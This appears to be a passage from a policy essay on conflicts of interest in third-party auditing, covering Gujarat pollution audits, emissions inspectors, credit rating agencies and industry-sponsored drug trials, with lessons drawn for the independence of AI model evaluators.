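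The parts of the Gujarat package probably also depend on each other. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could pick lenient ones. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody checked their work, they could take a bribe or skip the measurements. If auditors were only paid more, they might keep the extra money without doing better audits. A reform that copied only one part could therefore achieve much less.

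This may also explain why fixed pay had so little effect in the laboratory. Agents on a fixed fee still worked for a buyer or a seller, while plants in Gujarat no longer chose their auditors. But the back-checks could equally explain the difference, since the laboratory agents had only a $3 bonus as an incentive to be accurate.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the colleges doing the back-checks began to collude with auditors. They also suggest that longer assignments might suit financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments might probably suit AI evaluation too, because a new team has to learn how a developer's systems work.

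### Inspectors who change workplaces

In many US cities, private garages test cars for excessive emissions. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's future business, and a skilled mechanic can get almost any car through the test with temporary adjustments. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) examines more than three million tests from one northern state in 2003 and 2004 to find out whether leniency depends on the inspector or the garage.

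The study followed 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one garage to see whether their pass rates changed from one garage to another. It estimated each garage's leniency from the pass rates of its other inspectors, adjusting for differences in the cars, such as age, mileage and model. An inspector who moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher became about 2 points more likely to pass a car. The change seemed to happen almost at once, which suggests that inspectors were responding to the new garage's incentives or rules rather than slowly absorbing its values.

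The effect was about 4 points at garages that did more than 1,000 tests over the two years and about 1 point at smaller ones. Inspectors who personally did the most tests changed the least. Pierce and Snyder conclude that employers influence how honestly people behave but that people also have their own persistent ethics. If the same holds for AI evaluators, a tester who moves from a lax organisation to a strict one would become somewhat stricter but keep some old habits, so checks on individuals would still be worthwhile.

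This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, as Pierce and Snyder acknowledge. Inspectors chose where to work, and those who were becoming more lenient may have preferred lenient garages. The data also can't separate the effects of pay, company policy and colleagues. Every garage still depended on car owners for business, so inspectors who changed jobs stayed within the same basic arrangement. The modest effect is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if car owners could no longer choose their garage.

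Competition between garages seems to make them more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Deck and Tracy are more optimistic about competition in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

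The two findings are compatible because the customers want different things. Deck and Tracy's clients needed to know what was in the jar, so they had a reason to prefer an honest adviser, whereas a car owner mostly wants to pass the inspection. A developer that chooses its own evaluator is more like the car owner, unless it needs a tough assessment to convince somebody else.

### Checking an AI evaluator's work

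Gujarat's back-checks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, typically about ten days later. For some AI evaluations, a second team can similarly run the same automated questions on the same version of a model and compare the scores.

Expert probing is much harder to check. Suppose one team spends three weeks trying to get round a model's safeguards and fails, and then a second team succeeds in four days. The first team may have gone easy on the developer, but it may also have been less skilled or less lucky. A detailed record of what it tried would help to distinguish these explanations. The second team would also need access to the same version of the model.

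Plants in Gujarat were in a weaker position than AI developers. They had to submit an audit, and the regulator could close a plant that didn't or cut off its water and electricity, although around 30 percent of the plants in the trial filed no report in a given year. Because the law already required plants to have an auditor, random assignment only had to take away their choice of which one. A developer that can refuse all outside testing would keep much of its influence even if somebody else chose and paid the evaluator.

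Misreporting can also show up as a pattern across many results, like the cluster of readings just below Gujarat's legal limit. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a similar break at the legal limit for car emissions. When the state tightened that limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. AI evaluators produce far fewer comparable results. A trial would need about 40 independent, checked results under each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even an improvement as large as Gujarat's, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Several tests of one model would not count as independent, so evaluators would probably have to pool their results.

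Another option is to plant something for the evaluator to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes the thing being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI version could give several evaluators a model with a planted flaw and record which of them reported it. Unlike a back-check, this test would have a known right answer. But an evaluator that missed the flaw might be honest but unskilled, and the test would reveal little about candour if evaluators could tell that no developer's release depended on the result.

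## Credit rating agencies: what changed when the payer changed

The Gujarat trial simultaneously changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor. Credit ratings offer a cleaner test of the effect of payment alone, because in 1974 one large agency began charging the companies it rated while its main rival's arrangements stayed the same.

Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to C, with D for a borrower that has already defaulted. Agencies divide most grades into steps called notches, such as A+, A and A−. Some investors are allowed to buy only bonds above a certain grade, and a borrower with a higher rating usually pays less interest. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business.

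### From investors' fees to issuers' fees

For most of the twentieth century, the agencies sold their ratings to investors by subscription. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee report, the business stagnated for decades after the agencies failed to foresee the fall in bond prices that began in 1929. Moody's started charging the issuers of bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. The reason for the change remains unsettled. One common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. Another is that issuers increasingly needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions, and so were willing to pay.

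Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy could not easily explain this, since it should have affected Moody's ratings too.

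S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general loosening of S&P's standards would have raised the other bonds' ratings too.

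Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the same switch more favourably. An issuer that has a contract with an agency may share non-public information with it, which may improve the agency's ratings. Bonsall found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this reading, S&P's higher ratings were better informed.

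Both accounts could be partly right. An agency can get better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones and still rate all of them slightly too high. The disagreement matters for AI evaluation because a closer relationship with a developer may also give an evaluator better information while making it more lenient. In the 1970s, the issuer's fee and information came under the same contract, but a regulator can separate them, for instance by making issuers share their data with agencies they haven't hired.

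Having investors pay for ratings again would not remove all bias, because an investor that already owns a bond would like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor client's position, although less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence that ratings are inflated when issuers pay, but argues that removing the incentive to inflate would not by itself make ratings accurate.

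### Mortgage securities before 2008

Jiang and colleagues found a modest effect. The much larger failures of the 2000s came from a newer product, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds, many of them backed by mortgages, whose income goes to investors in a fixed order. Investors in the top slice, or tranche, receive their money first, and those at the bottom bear the first losses. The larger the share of the deal rated AAA, the more cheaply the bank can finance it.

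This gave banks a good deal of control over their own ratings. They could run an agency's software for free before asking for a rating, and redesign a deal that fell short. Selling the deal usually depended on getting particular grades. A bank that couldn't agree with an agency could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. CDOs began to make large losses in mid-2007, and the agencies downgraded a huge number of formerly AAA tranches in 2008 and 2009.

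Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big agencies. They compared the share of each deal that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. Their 2009 draft gives detailed figures for deals issued between 1997 and 2007.

The agency's model was fairly conventional, and its results correlated at 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built. But the AAA share that the model calculated correlated at only 0.49 with the actual share, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation between deals. The difference came from adjustments the agency made outside the model, 84 percent of which favoured the issuer. On average, the adjustments raised the AAA share of a deal by 12.1 percentage points.

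The agency raised the AAA share most for the deals that did worst in its model. In the bottom fifth, the model supported a AAA rating for 42.6 percent of the average deal, and the agency raised this to 69.4 percent. It made almost no adjustment in the top fifth. The agency also departed from its own published limits on the chance of default. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches sold before April 2007 met the AAA limit, and most of the rest met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its limits, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

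An analyst may have good reason to depart from a model, such as knowing something it leaves out. Griffin and Tang therefore checked whether the manager's experience, insurance or other protections could explain the adjustments, and found they could not. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later. The adjustments evidently made the ratings less accurate, but this doesn't show why the agency made them. It may have wanted the fee. Its analysts may also have come to see about 70 or 80 percent AAA as normal for a CDO and treated a lower figure as a fault in the model.

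Internal documents provide some evidence about motives, but it is less decisive than one might expect. The Senate report quotes emails showing that senior staff at Moody's and S&P knew the mortgage market was deteriorating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, searched more than two million emails, but Griffin and Tang judged that the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing messages. The US Department of Justice later sued S&P, alleging that its business relationships with investment banks had influenced its ratings, and S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015.

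*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) looks more directly at commercial pressure. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, the opposite of what would be expected if issuers had simply collected honest opinions and published the best one. The agencies also tended to adjust their ratings upward when their competitor had made more lenient assumptions. The paper calls this catering, meaning that an agency changes its own rating to match a rival's offer. Some shopping probably took place as well, since Griffin and Tang cite work by Benmelech and Dlugosz that found signs of it. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because requiring agencies to publish every rating would expose shopping but do little about two agencies that had both already relaxed their standards.

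### What a third agency did to the other two

If catering is common, more competition could make ratings worse. Moody's and S&P had the market largely to themselves until Fitch grew into a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings went up, corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded, and became worse at predicting defaults. Their 2009 draft connects this to reputation, since a good name is worth less to an agency if competitors will take much of the future business anyway.

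Fitch did not gain customers at random, though. It may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were going to rise for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for this and found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels. The evidence from government debt is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also reports that tighter regulation weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

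These studies give little reason to expect that adding evaluators will by itself improve quality, at least while the party under review chooses among them. But they do not justify the stronger claim that competition corrupts ratings.

### Consulting fees and the firewall

Rating agencies also sell advice. For example, an issuer can pay to learn how a merger would affect its rating, or buy help with risk management. An agency may then rate the issuer generously to protect its consulting income. Agencies say they separate the two businesses with a firewall, usually by putting consulting in a different subsidiary.

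A 2010 rule in India made rating agencies disclose which of the issuers they rated also paid them for other services. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used these disclosures for 2010 to 2015 to test whether such payments were associated with different ratings. The data cover 7,083 firms, of which 473 bought other services at some point. For firms rated by more than one agency, the main test compares ratings from agencies that sold the firm other services with ratings of the same firm in the same year from agencies that did not. This holds the firm's credit risk constant across the ratings being compared.

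Agencies rated a firm about 0.3 notches higher when they had a consulting contract with it, and larger payments were associated with higher ratings. The gap was about one notch for firms that were near an important rating threshold and had received different ratings from different agencies, but Baghai and Becker advise caution about that figure because they selected those firms partly by their ratings. Consulting clients also defaulted more often than other firms with the same rating, which suggests they had not deserved their higher ratings.

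This is good evidence that the ratings were too high, but weaker evidence that the fees caused it. A firm might give its consulting work to whichever agency already rated it most generously, and a comparison within a single year can't rule that out. Payments from the previous year predicted current ratings at least as well as current payments did, which is consistent with the money coming first but doesn't prove it. Baghai and Becker also mention a small study of US bonds by Butler and Cornaggia, which found no significant link between the size of the rating fee and the rating, though with a wide margin of error.

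The Indian agencies had firewalls throughout the period, but these evidently did not prevent the pattern. One reason may be that a firewall separates employees but leaves the owner with an interest in both businesses. The separation can also be incomplete. Baghai and Becker cite an SEC finding that the same analysts who set ratings also did the paid assessments of hypothetical deals. Robin Monro-Davies, then head of Fitch, said in 2001 that an agency which had promised a company a triple-A would find it harder to change its mind later.

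The agencies' expansion into environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings has raised the same concern. According to a study summarised by the investment firm Mirova, ESG raters bought by Moody's and S&P began to favour clients of their parent's credit rating business after the acquisition, and their scores became less informative. The study's data do not show how this happened inside the companies or fully exclude other explanations.

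### Analysts who leave for the companies they rate

Fees create a conflict of interest for the agency, but an individual analyst may also be hoping for a job at an investment bank. These banks often hire from rating agencies and pay better. Two careful studies of analysts who moved to banks seem to contradict each other.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who went to work for firms they had rated. It compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms and measured how the gap changed before each analyst left. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, by an average of 0.18 to 0.23 notches according to Chicago Booth's account of the study. The inflated ratings also became less informative. The study found no sign that the same analysts inflated the ratings of other firms, so general leniency does not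 explain the result.

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed the careers of 245 Moody's analysts who worked on 24,406 ratings of securitised products, such as mortgage securities, issued between 2000 and 2009. About 27 percent of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's. Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected each rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records. A measure based on actual losses gave similar results. Kempf compared analysts only with colleagues rating the same type of product at the same time.

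An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average was 78 percent more likely to join one of these banks, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. The prospect of a job also seemed to make analysts work harder. To test this, Kempf used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other products. Both approaches suggested that a one standard deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38 to 44 percent. These estimates assume that a colleague's departure affects an analyst's work only by raising the analyst's own hopes of being hired, which is plausible but hard to verify.

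The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile, because Kempf also found favours. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, though general optimism did not help them get hired. According to ProMarket's report on the research, departing analysts became less accurate about their future employers' securities shortly before they left Moody's. Those securities were a small part of their work. In the sample for Kempf's 2017 draft, analysts were almost four times as likely to be hired soon by a bank whose products they were not rating as by one whose products they were.

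An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an analyst who hopes to join a bank rates 100 deals, five of them from the bank that eventually makes a job offer. Ambition reduces the analyst's average error by 0.1 notches on the other 95 deals and increases it by 0.2 notches on those five. The average error over all 100 deals falls by 0.085 notches. A study of all the analyst's ratings would therefore find better work, even though the ratings of the future employer's deals show favouritism.

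The choice of data reinforces this. Cornaggia and colleagues used disclosures that the law requires when analysts move to companies they helped to rate, so every case involved a relationship in which favours are likely. Kempf's 2017 draft describes the same divide in research on other professions. Studies of everyone who leaves for industry tend to find that the leavers did better work, while studies limited to people who had dealt with their future employer tend to find favours. For instance, lawyers who left the SEC for private firms had been more aggressive than their colleagues, but Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 10 to 16 percent more patents to the companies they later joined.

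Other explanations are possible. Cornaggia and colleagues studied corporate bonds, whereas Kempf studied securitised products. The SEC lawyers may have chosen cases that were easy to win. Wollmann wonders whether private agencies, which can lose customers, discipline their staff in a way that government offices don't. Favouritism also doesn't require a deliberate bargain, because a bank may prefer an analyst who already thinks well of it.

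The main lesson for designing rules is to make them specific. Kempf argues that banning analysts from moving to any bank could lower the quality of ratings by removing a reason to work hard, and would do more damage than banning moves only to banks whose deals the analyst had recently rated.

### Rules for analysts and rules for agencies

US law now contains both kinds of remedy. Several rules deal with particular people. An SEC rule bars anyone who helps decide a rating from negotiating the fee for it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the financial crisis, requires agencies to disclose when analysts move to companies they helped rate. It also requires look-back reviews, in which the agency re-examines a departed analyst's ratings of the new employer and corrects any that the conflict influenced.

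A look-back review fits the findings of Cornaggia and colleagues well because it examines the ratings most likely to be inflated. Its weakness is that the agency reviews its own work, and investors may already have relied on the rating by then. The ban on fee negotiations is easier to evade in spirit, because an analyst who never discusses fees still knows who the large clients are. The agency would still need those clients even if all of the analyst's colleagues were replaced.

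Agencies have also broken the simpler rules. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, reported that in that year's examinations the SEC found four smaller agencies had failed to separate their analysts from the business side. It also found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and that all the large agencies had kept inadequate records of rating decisions. The SEC found these failures because it had the right to see the agencies' files every year.

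Since 2009, SEC rules have barred an agency from rating a product that it or an affiliate helped to design, although Baghai and Becker point out that it is hard to tell design advice from the ordinary feedback an issuer gets during a rating. Another SEC rule requires arrangers of securitised products to give other agencies the same information they give the agency they hire, so that the others can also publish ratings. This weakens the link between payment and access that Bonsall considered valuable, but an agency that isn't hired still has to find the money to do the work.

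A third restriction limits dependence on any one client. Under the "10% rule", an agency may not issue ratings paid for by a client that provides 10 percent or more of its annual net revenue. The SEC still enforces it. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC refused a temporary exemption to Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that had received an unusually large order from one client in November 2025. The rule mainly constrains small agencies, since hardly any client could provide a tenth of Moody's revenue. It also allows an agency to depend entirely on issuers as a group, though the agency would need at least 11 of them to comply.

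The most ambitious proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's amendment, which would have had a board assign an agency to each new securitised product. In the final Act, Congress replaced the amendment with section 939F, which required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate.

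The SEC delivered its study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, the study examined an assignment system, changes to the information-sharing rule, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended none of them, only a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the findings. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 and adopted a large package of other rules for rating agencies in 2014, but never introduced an assignment system. The SEC's list *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, which runs to April 2026, includes no later study of the subject. Issuers therefore still choose and pay most of the agencies that rate them, and the SEC examines the agencies every year.

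The American case illustrates the political difficulty of assignment. Even after a financial crisis to which ratings had contributed, Congress left the decision to a regulator, and the regulator let it lapse. Because nobody tried assignment there, this history is not evidence that it fails, and Gujarat remains the better guide to its effects.

### How far the comparison with AI evaluation goes

Rating agencies depend on fees from the companies they grade, whereas METR takes no money from AI companies and a government institute has a public budget. The rating studies are therefore most relevant to evaluators that sell their services to developers. Applying them to an evaluator that depends on developers only for access requires assuming that the fear of losing access influences people much as the fear of losing a fee does. That assumption is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it.

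Ratings can also be checked against outcomes, because many borrowers are rated and each either defaults or doesn't. Baghai and Becker's default test drew on 706 defaults in 18,707 yearly observations of firms, which was enough to detect ratings that were too high by only a fraction of a notch. AI evaluation has no agreed equivalent of a default and far fewer results to compare, so an outside researcher probably could not detect leniency on the scale found in India.

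Kempf's more hopeful findings may also not apply well to AI evaluation. Banks could see which Moody's analysts were accurate because later corrections revealed it, and most of the analysts they hired had not recently rated their deals. An AI developer can't easily see which evaluators are accurate. Only a handful of leading developers exist, so an evaluator who moves to one has quite likely tested its models, and the rating studies found favours when analysts' ratings involved their future employers.

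The size of the bias varied widely by product. For ordinary corporate bonds, which agencies had rated for decades, the studies found distortions of a fraction of a notch. For CDOs, Griffin and Tang estimated a drop from AAA to BBB. CDOs were new and complicated, each deal was different, analysts had wide discretion, and banks could run the agency's model themselves before submitting a deal. Most of this is also true of AI evaluation, where a developer can often run the same tests in advance. The CDO market is probably the closer comparison, although the corporate bond studies have cleaner designs.

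## Clinical trials: sponsorship, data control and safety boards

A bond issuer chooses and pays its rating agency, but the agency writes the rating. A drug company can control much more, because it often designs and pays for the trial of its own drug, holds the data and reviews the article before a journal sees it. Drug trials are easier to study than credit ratings in one respect, because different funders have often tested the same drugs. Since about 2000, journals and governments have tried several remedies under which the company still pays for the trial.

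### Who runs a drug trial

Before a regulator approves a drug, the manufacturer usually tests it on people in three phases, each with more participants than the last. Phase IV trials, run after approval, gather further evidence of safety and benefit and supply material for marketing. A typical late-stage trial randomly assigns some patients to the new drug and the rest to a placebo or an existing treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who received what. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average and that industry funds about 70 percent of trials.

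The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. It typically contracts with university doctors, known as investigators, to recruit and treat the patients, and it may hire a contract research organisation to do much of the other work. An ethics committee has to approve the trial's written plan, called the protocol.

*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes several other roles. Site monitors, who generally work for the sponsor or its contractor, check that hospitals follow the protocol. A separate committee may decide whether each reported event, such as a heart attack, meets the trial's definition, without knowing which treatment the patient received. A data monitoring committee may watch the results as they come in. The FDA reviews the evidence when the company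 applies to sell the drug.

Companies often help to analyse and write up clinical trials as well as fund them. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports on a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Of these, 68 percent had some industry funding, 59 percent had industry authors and 47 percent had industry analysts.

### Results when the manufacturer pays

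Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored ones did.

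Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. The pattern may not hold in every field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that six of 11 earlier studies of surgical research did not find a link with sponsorship.

The Cochrane review also checked for standard flaws in medical studies, such as assigning treatments in a predictable order or losing track of patients. Sponsored studies were no worse on most of these and did better on blinding, but their conclusions matched their results less often. A checklist of good methods would therefore miss whatever produces the difference between sponsored and other studies. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases".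 An AI evaluator could likewise follow every good testing practice on a checklist and still produce a report that favours the developer.

Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, so Oostrom compares trials of exactly the same pair of drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

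The main analysis covers 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49 percent more effective against the same competitor when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it was not. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an average advantage of 0.35 over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial. The manufacturer's involvement also raised the chance of a statistically significant advantage from about 24 to 34 percent.

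Drug trials can report much better results when the manufacturer is involved. In placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine with the manufacturer's involvement, 47 percent of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31 percent on the placebo. In the other paroxetine trials, the figures were 25 and 23 percent. This is only one drug, however, and in some other comparisons the sponsored trials had less favourable results. The antipsychotic trials were too few to show a significant effect by themselves.

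A funder that is independent of a drug's manufacturer can still be biased. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 83 percent when comparing only industry-funded trials, where a rival often had a stake in the other drug, and 39 percent when comparing against trials with no industry funding. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of diabetes drugs, similarly found less favourable results when a competitor sponsored the trial. An AI evaluator that depends on one developer could therefore be too harsh on another.

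### Investigators' personal ties

Investigators' personal financial ties to industry are also associated with favourable results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a study of 190 trials by Ahn and colleagues (2017), which found more positive results in trials with declared conflicts of interest. Lead investigators had financial ties to industry in 76 percent of positive trials and 49 percent of negative ones, and the association remained after adjustment for who had funded the trial.

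This suggests that sponsorship does not fully account for the effect of personal ties. Sponsorship also seems to have an effect that personal ties do not explain. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer had funded the trial, employed an author or had some other declared tie to one. Leaving out the cases that rested only on declared conflicts reduced the sponsorship effect from 0.17 to 0.15 standard deviations. Most of the effect would therefore probably remain if investigators were banned from owning shares or taking consulting fees.

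The evidence on personal ties is also harder to interpret. Ahn and colleagues could not compare the same pair of drugs with and without a conflicted investigator, and companies may offer consulting work to researchers who are already having success with a drug. The study still supports keeping case-level rules, but it gives no reason to expect those rules to deal with sponsorship.

### How a sponsor can shape results within the rules

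A sponsor can influence a result without asking any investigator to cheat, for example by choosing a weak comparison drug. Oostrom found that companies tend to test their drugs against less effective alternatives than other funders do. The 49 percent figure excludes this advantage because it comes from comparisons within pairs of drugs.

The choice of patients can also affect a trial's conclusion. In 1996 an analysis without company funding concluded that St John's wort, a herbal supplement, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later funded a trial and concluded that the supplement did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed and that even the supplement's strongest supporters did not recommend it for them. Even if every doctor in such a trial followed the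 protocol exactly, the result could be correct for those patients but misleading about others.

A sponsor can also measure many outcomes and emphasise the best result. Suppose a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. Reporting only that outcome would make a failed trial look successful without altering any data.

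*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the FDA judged two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine negative. The article reporting these trials combined them and used a different method for handling patients who dropped out, which made the combined result significant. Its abstract highlighted this result, while the separate, non-significant results appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues calculated that combining the trials alone would not have made the result significant.

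The simplest option is to leave a trial unpublished. An earlier study by Turner's group, published in 2008, compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's own files. Those files include unsuccessful trials because companies seeking approval must submit the results of all their Phase II and III trials. They covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and the FDA considered about half of the trials positive. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, journals published all but one of the positive trials. Of 37 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, only four were published in a form that agreed with its assessment. The rest were either unpublished or presented more favourably.

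As a result, the average benefit of antidepressants over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's files. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 trials were unpublished. It also reports that using the FDA's data instead of the published data lowered the estimated benefit by 10 percent for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41 percent for nefazodone.

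Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials could explain between 50 and 90 percent of the sponsorship effect. This estimate relies on strong assumptions, including that the few unpublished trials researchers have obtained resemble the many they have not. Observable features of trial design, such as dose, length and patients' age, explained about 4 percent of the effect, with a margin of error from −38 to 45 percent. Oostrom could not observe other features, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

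Using investigators with no ties to the company would not prevent selective publication, because the company would still decide which of their trials to publish. Independent evaluators would likewise not stop an AI developer from publishing only its best evaluation.

### Who controls publication

Investigators can publish an unwelcome result themselves only if their agreement with the sponsor allows it. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined Danish trial protocols and found that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) studied a larger set of 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003.

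Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 (86 percent), the company had the right to reject a proposed article or at least to review it first. Only 39 gave the investigators complete freedom to publish. Where a company was the formal sponsor, 14 of 417 protocols gave them that freedom.

The 86 percent figure covers both a right to comment for a month and a veto, which is much stronger, because Kasenda and colleagues found the wording too ambiguous to separate them reliably. The agreements do not show how often companies used these powers. The researchers found full articles for 60 percent of both the company-sponsored and the investigator-sponsored trials, although the second group had some industry support too. But an investigator who knows that the company will review the article may soften it before anyone objects.

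Published articles seldom disclosed the agreements. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 protocols containing an agreement to published articles, and 197 of the articles did not mention it. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but in 18 of those cases the protocol restricted them. Authors' statements about their own independence were therefore unreliable, even when a document existed that contradicted them.

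The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the full data or their ability to analyse and publish it. Some have suggested that editors could also ask to see the contract. This would also help with AI evaluations, where the developer's say over publication is often disputed, because a published contract would show readers what the developer could have removed.

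### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of outside experts who examine a trial's results while it is running. They can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming patients, is clearly working or has little chance of working. Most members are doctors and trial specialists, and at least one should be a statistician.

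The sponsor, the trial's steering committee or both usually appoint the members of the safety board. The sponsor also screens them for conflicts of interest and pays them. The FDA's draft guidance says members should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors and no other role in the trial. It also says people with strong known views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. The board's charter, which sets out its rules, should explain how to deal with members who sit on other boards for related or competing products.

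A data monitoring committee is protected from sponsor influence mainly by its control of information. During the trial, it is often the only group that can compare results for patients on the drug with those for other patients. An independent statistician prepares the comparison and presents it in a closed session without the sponsor, which can attend only an open session on matters such as recruitment. The sponsor therefore cannot easily argue for a convenient reading of the results, because it has not seen them. The FDA also wants the committee's charter in place before the first interim analysis, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit the results.

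The committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. The sponsor must investigate recommendations about certain safety problems and report some of them to the FDA. The draft guidance asks sponsors to tell the FDA about every safety recommendation. The FDA may request the committee's records after the trial ends.

A committee chosen by the sponsor does not fully pass the replacement test, because new members would still owe their appointment and fee to the company. The FDA considers prior committee experience important for some members, especially the chair, which may give members a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that appoint them. A sponsor could also pick people it expects to be slow to stop a trial. The rules protect the committee well against interference during the trial, but they do much less to limit how the sponsor chooses its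 members.

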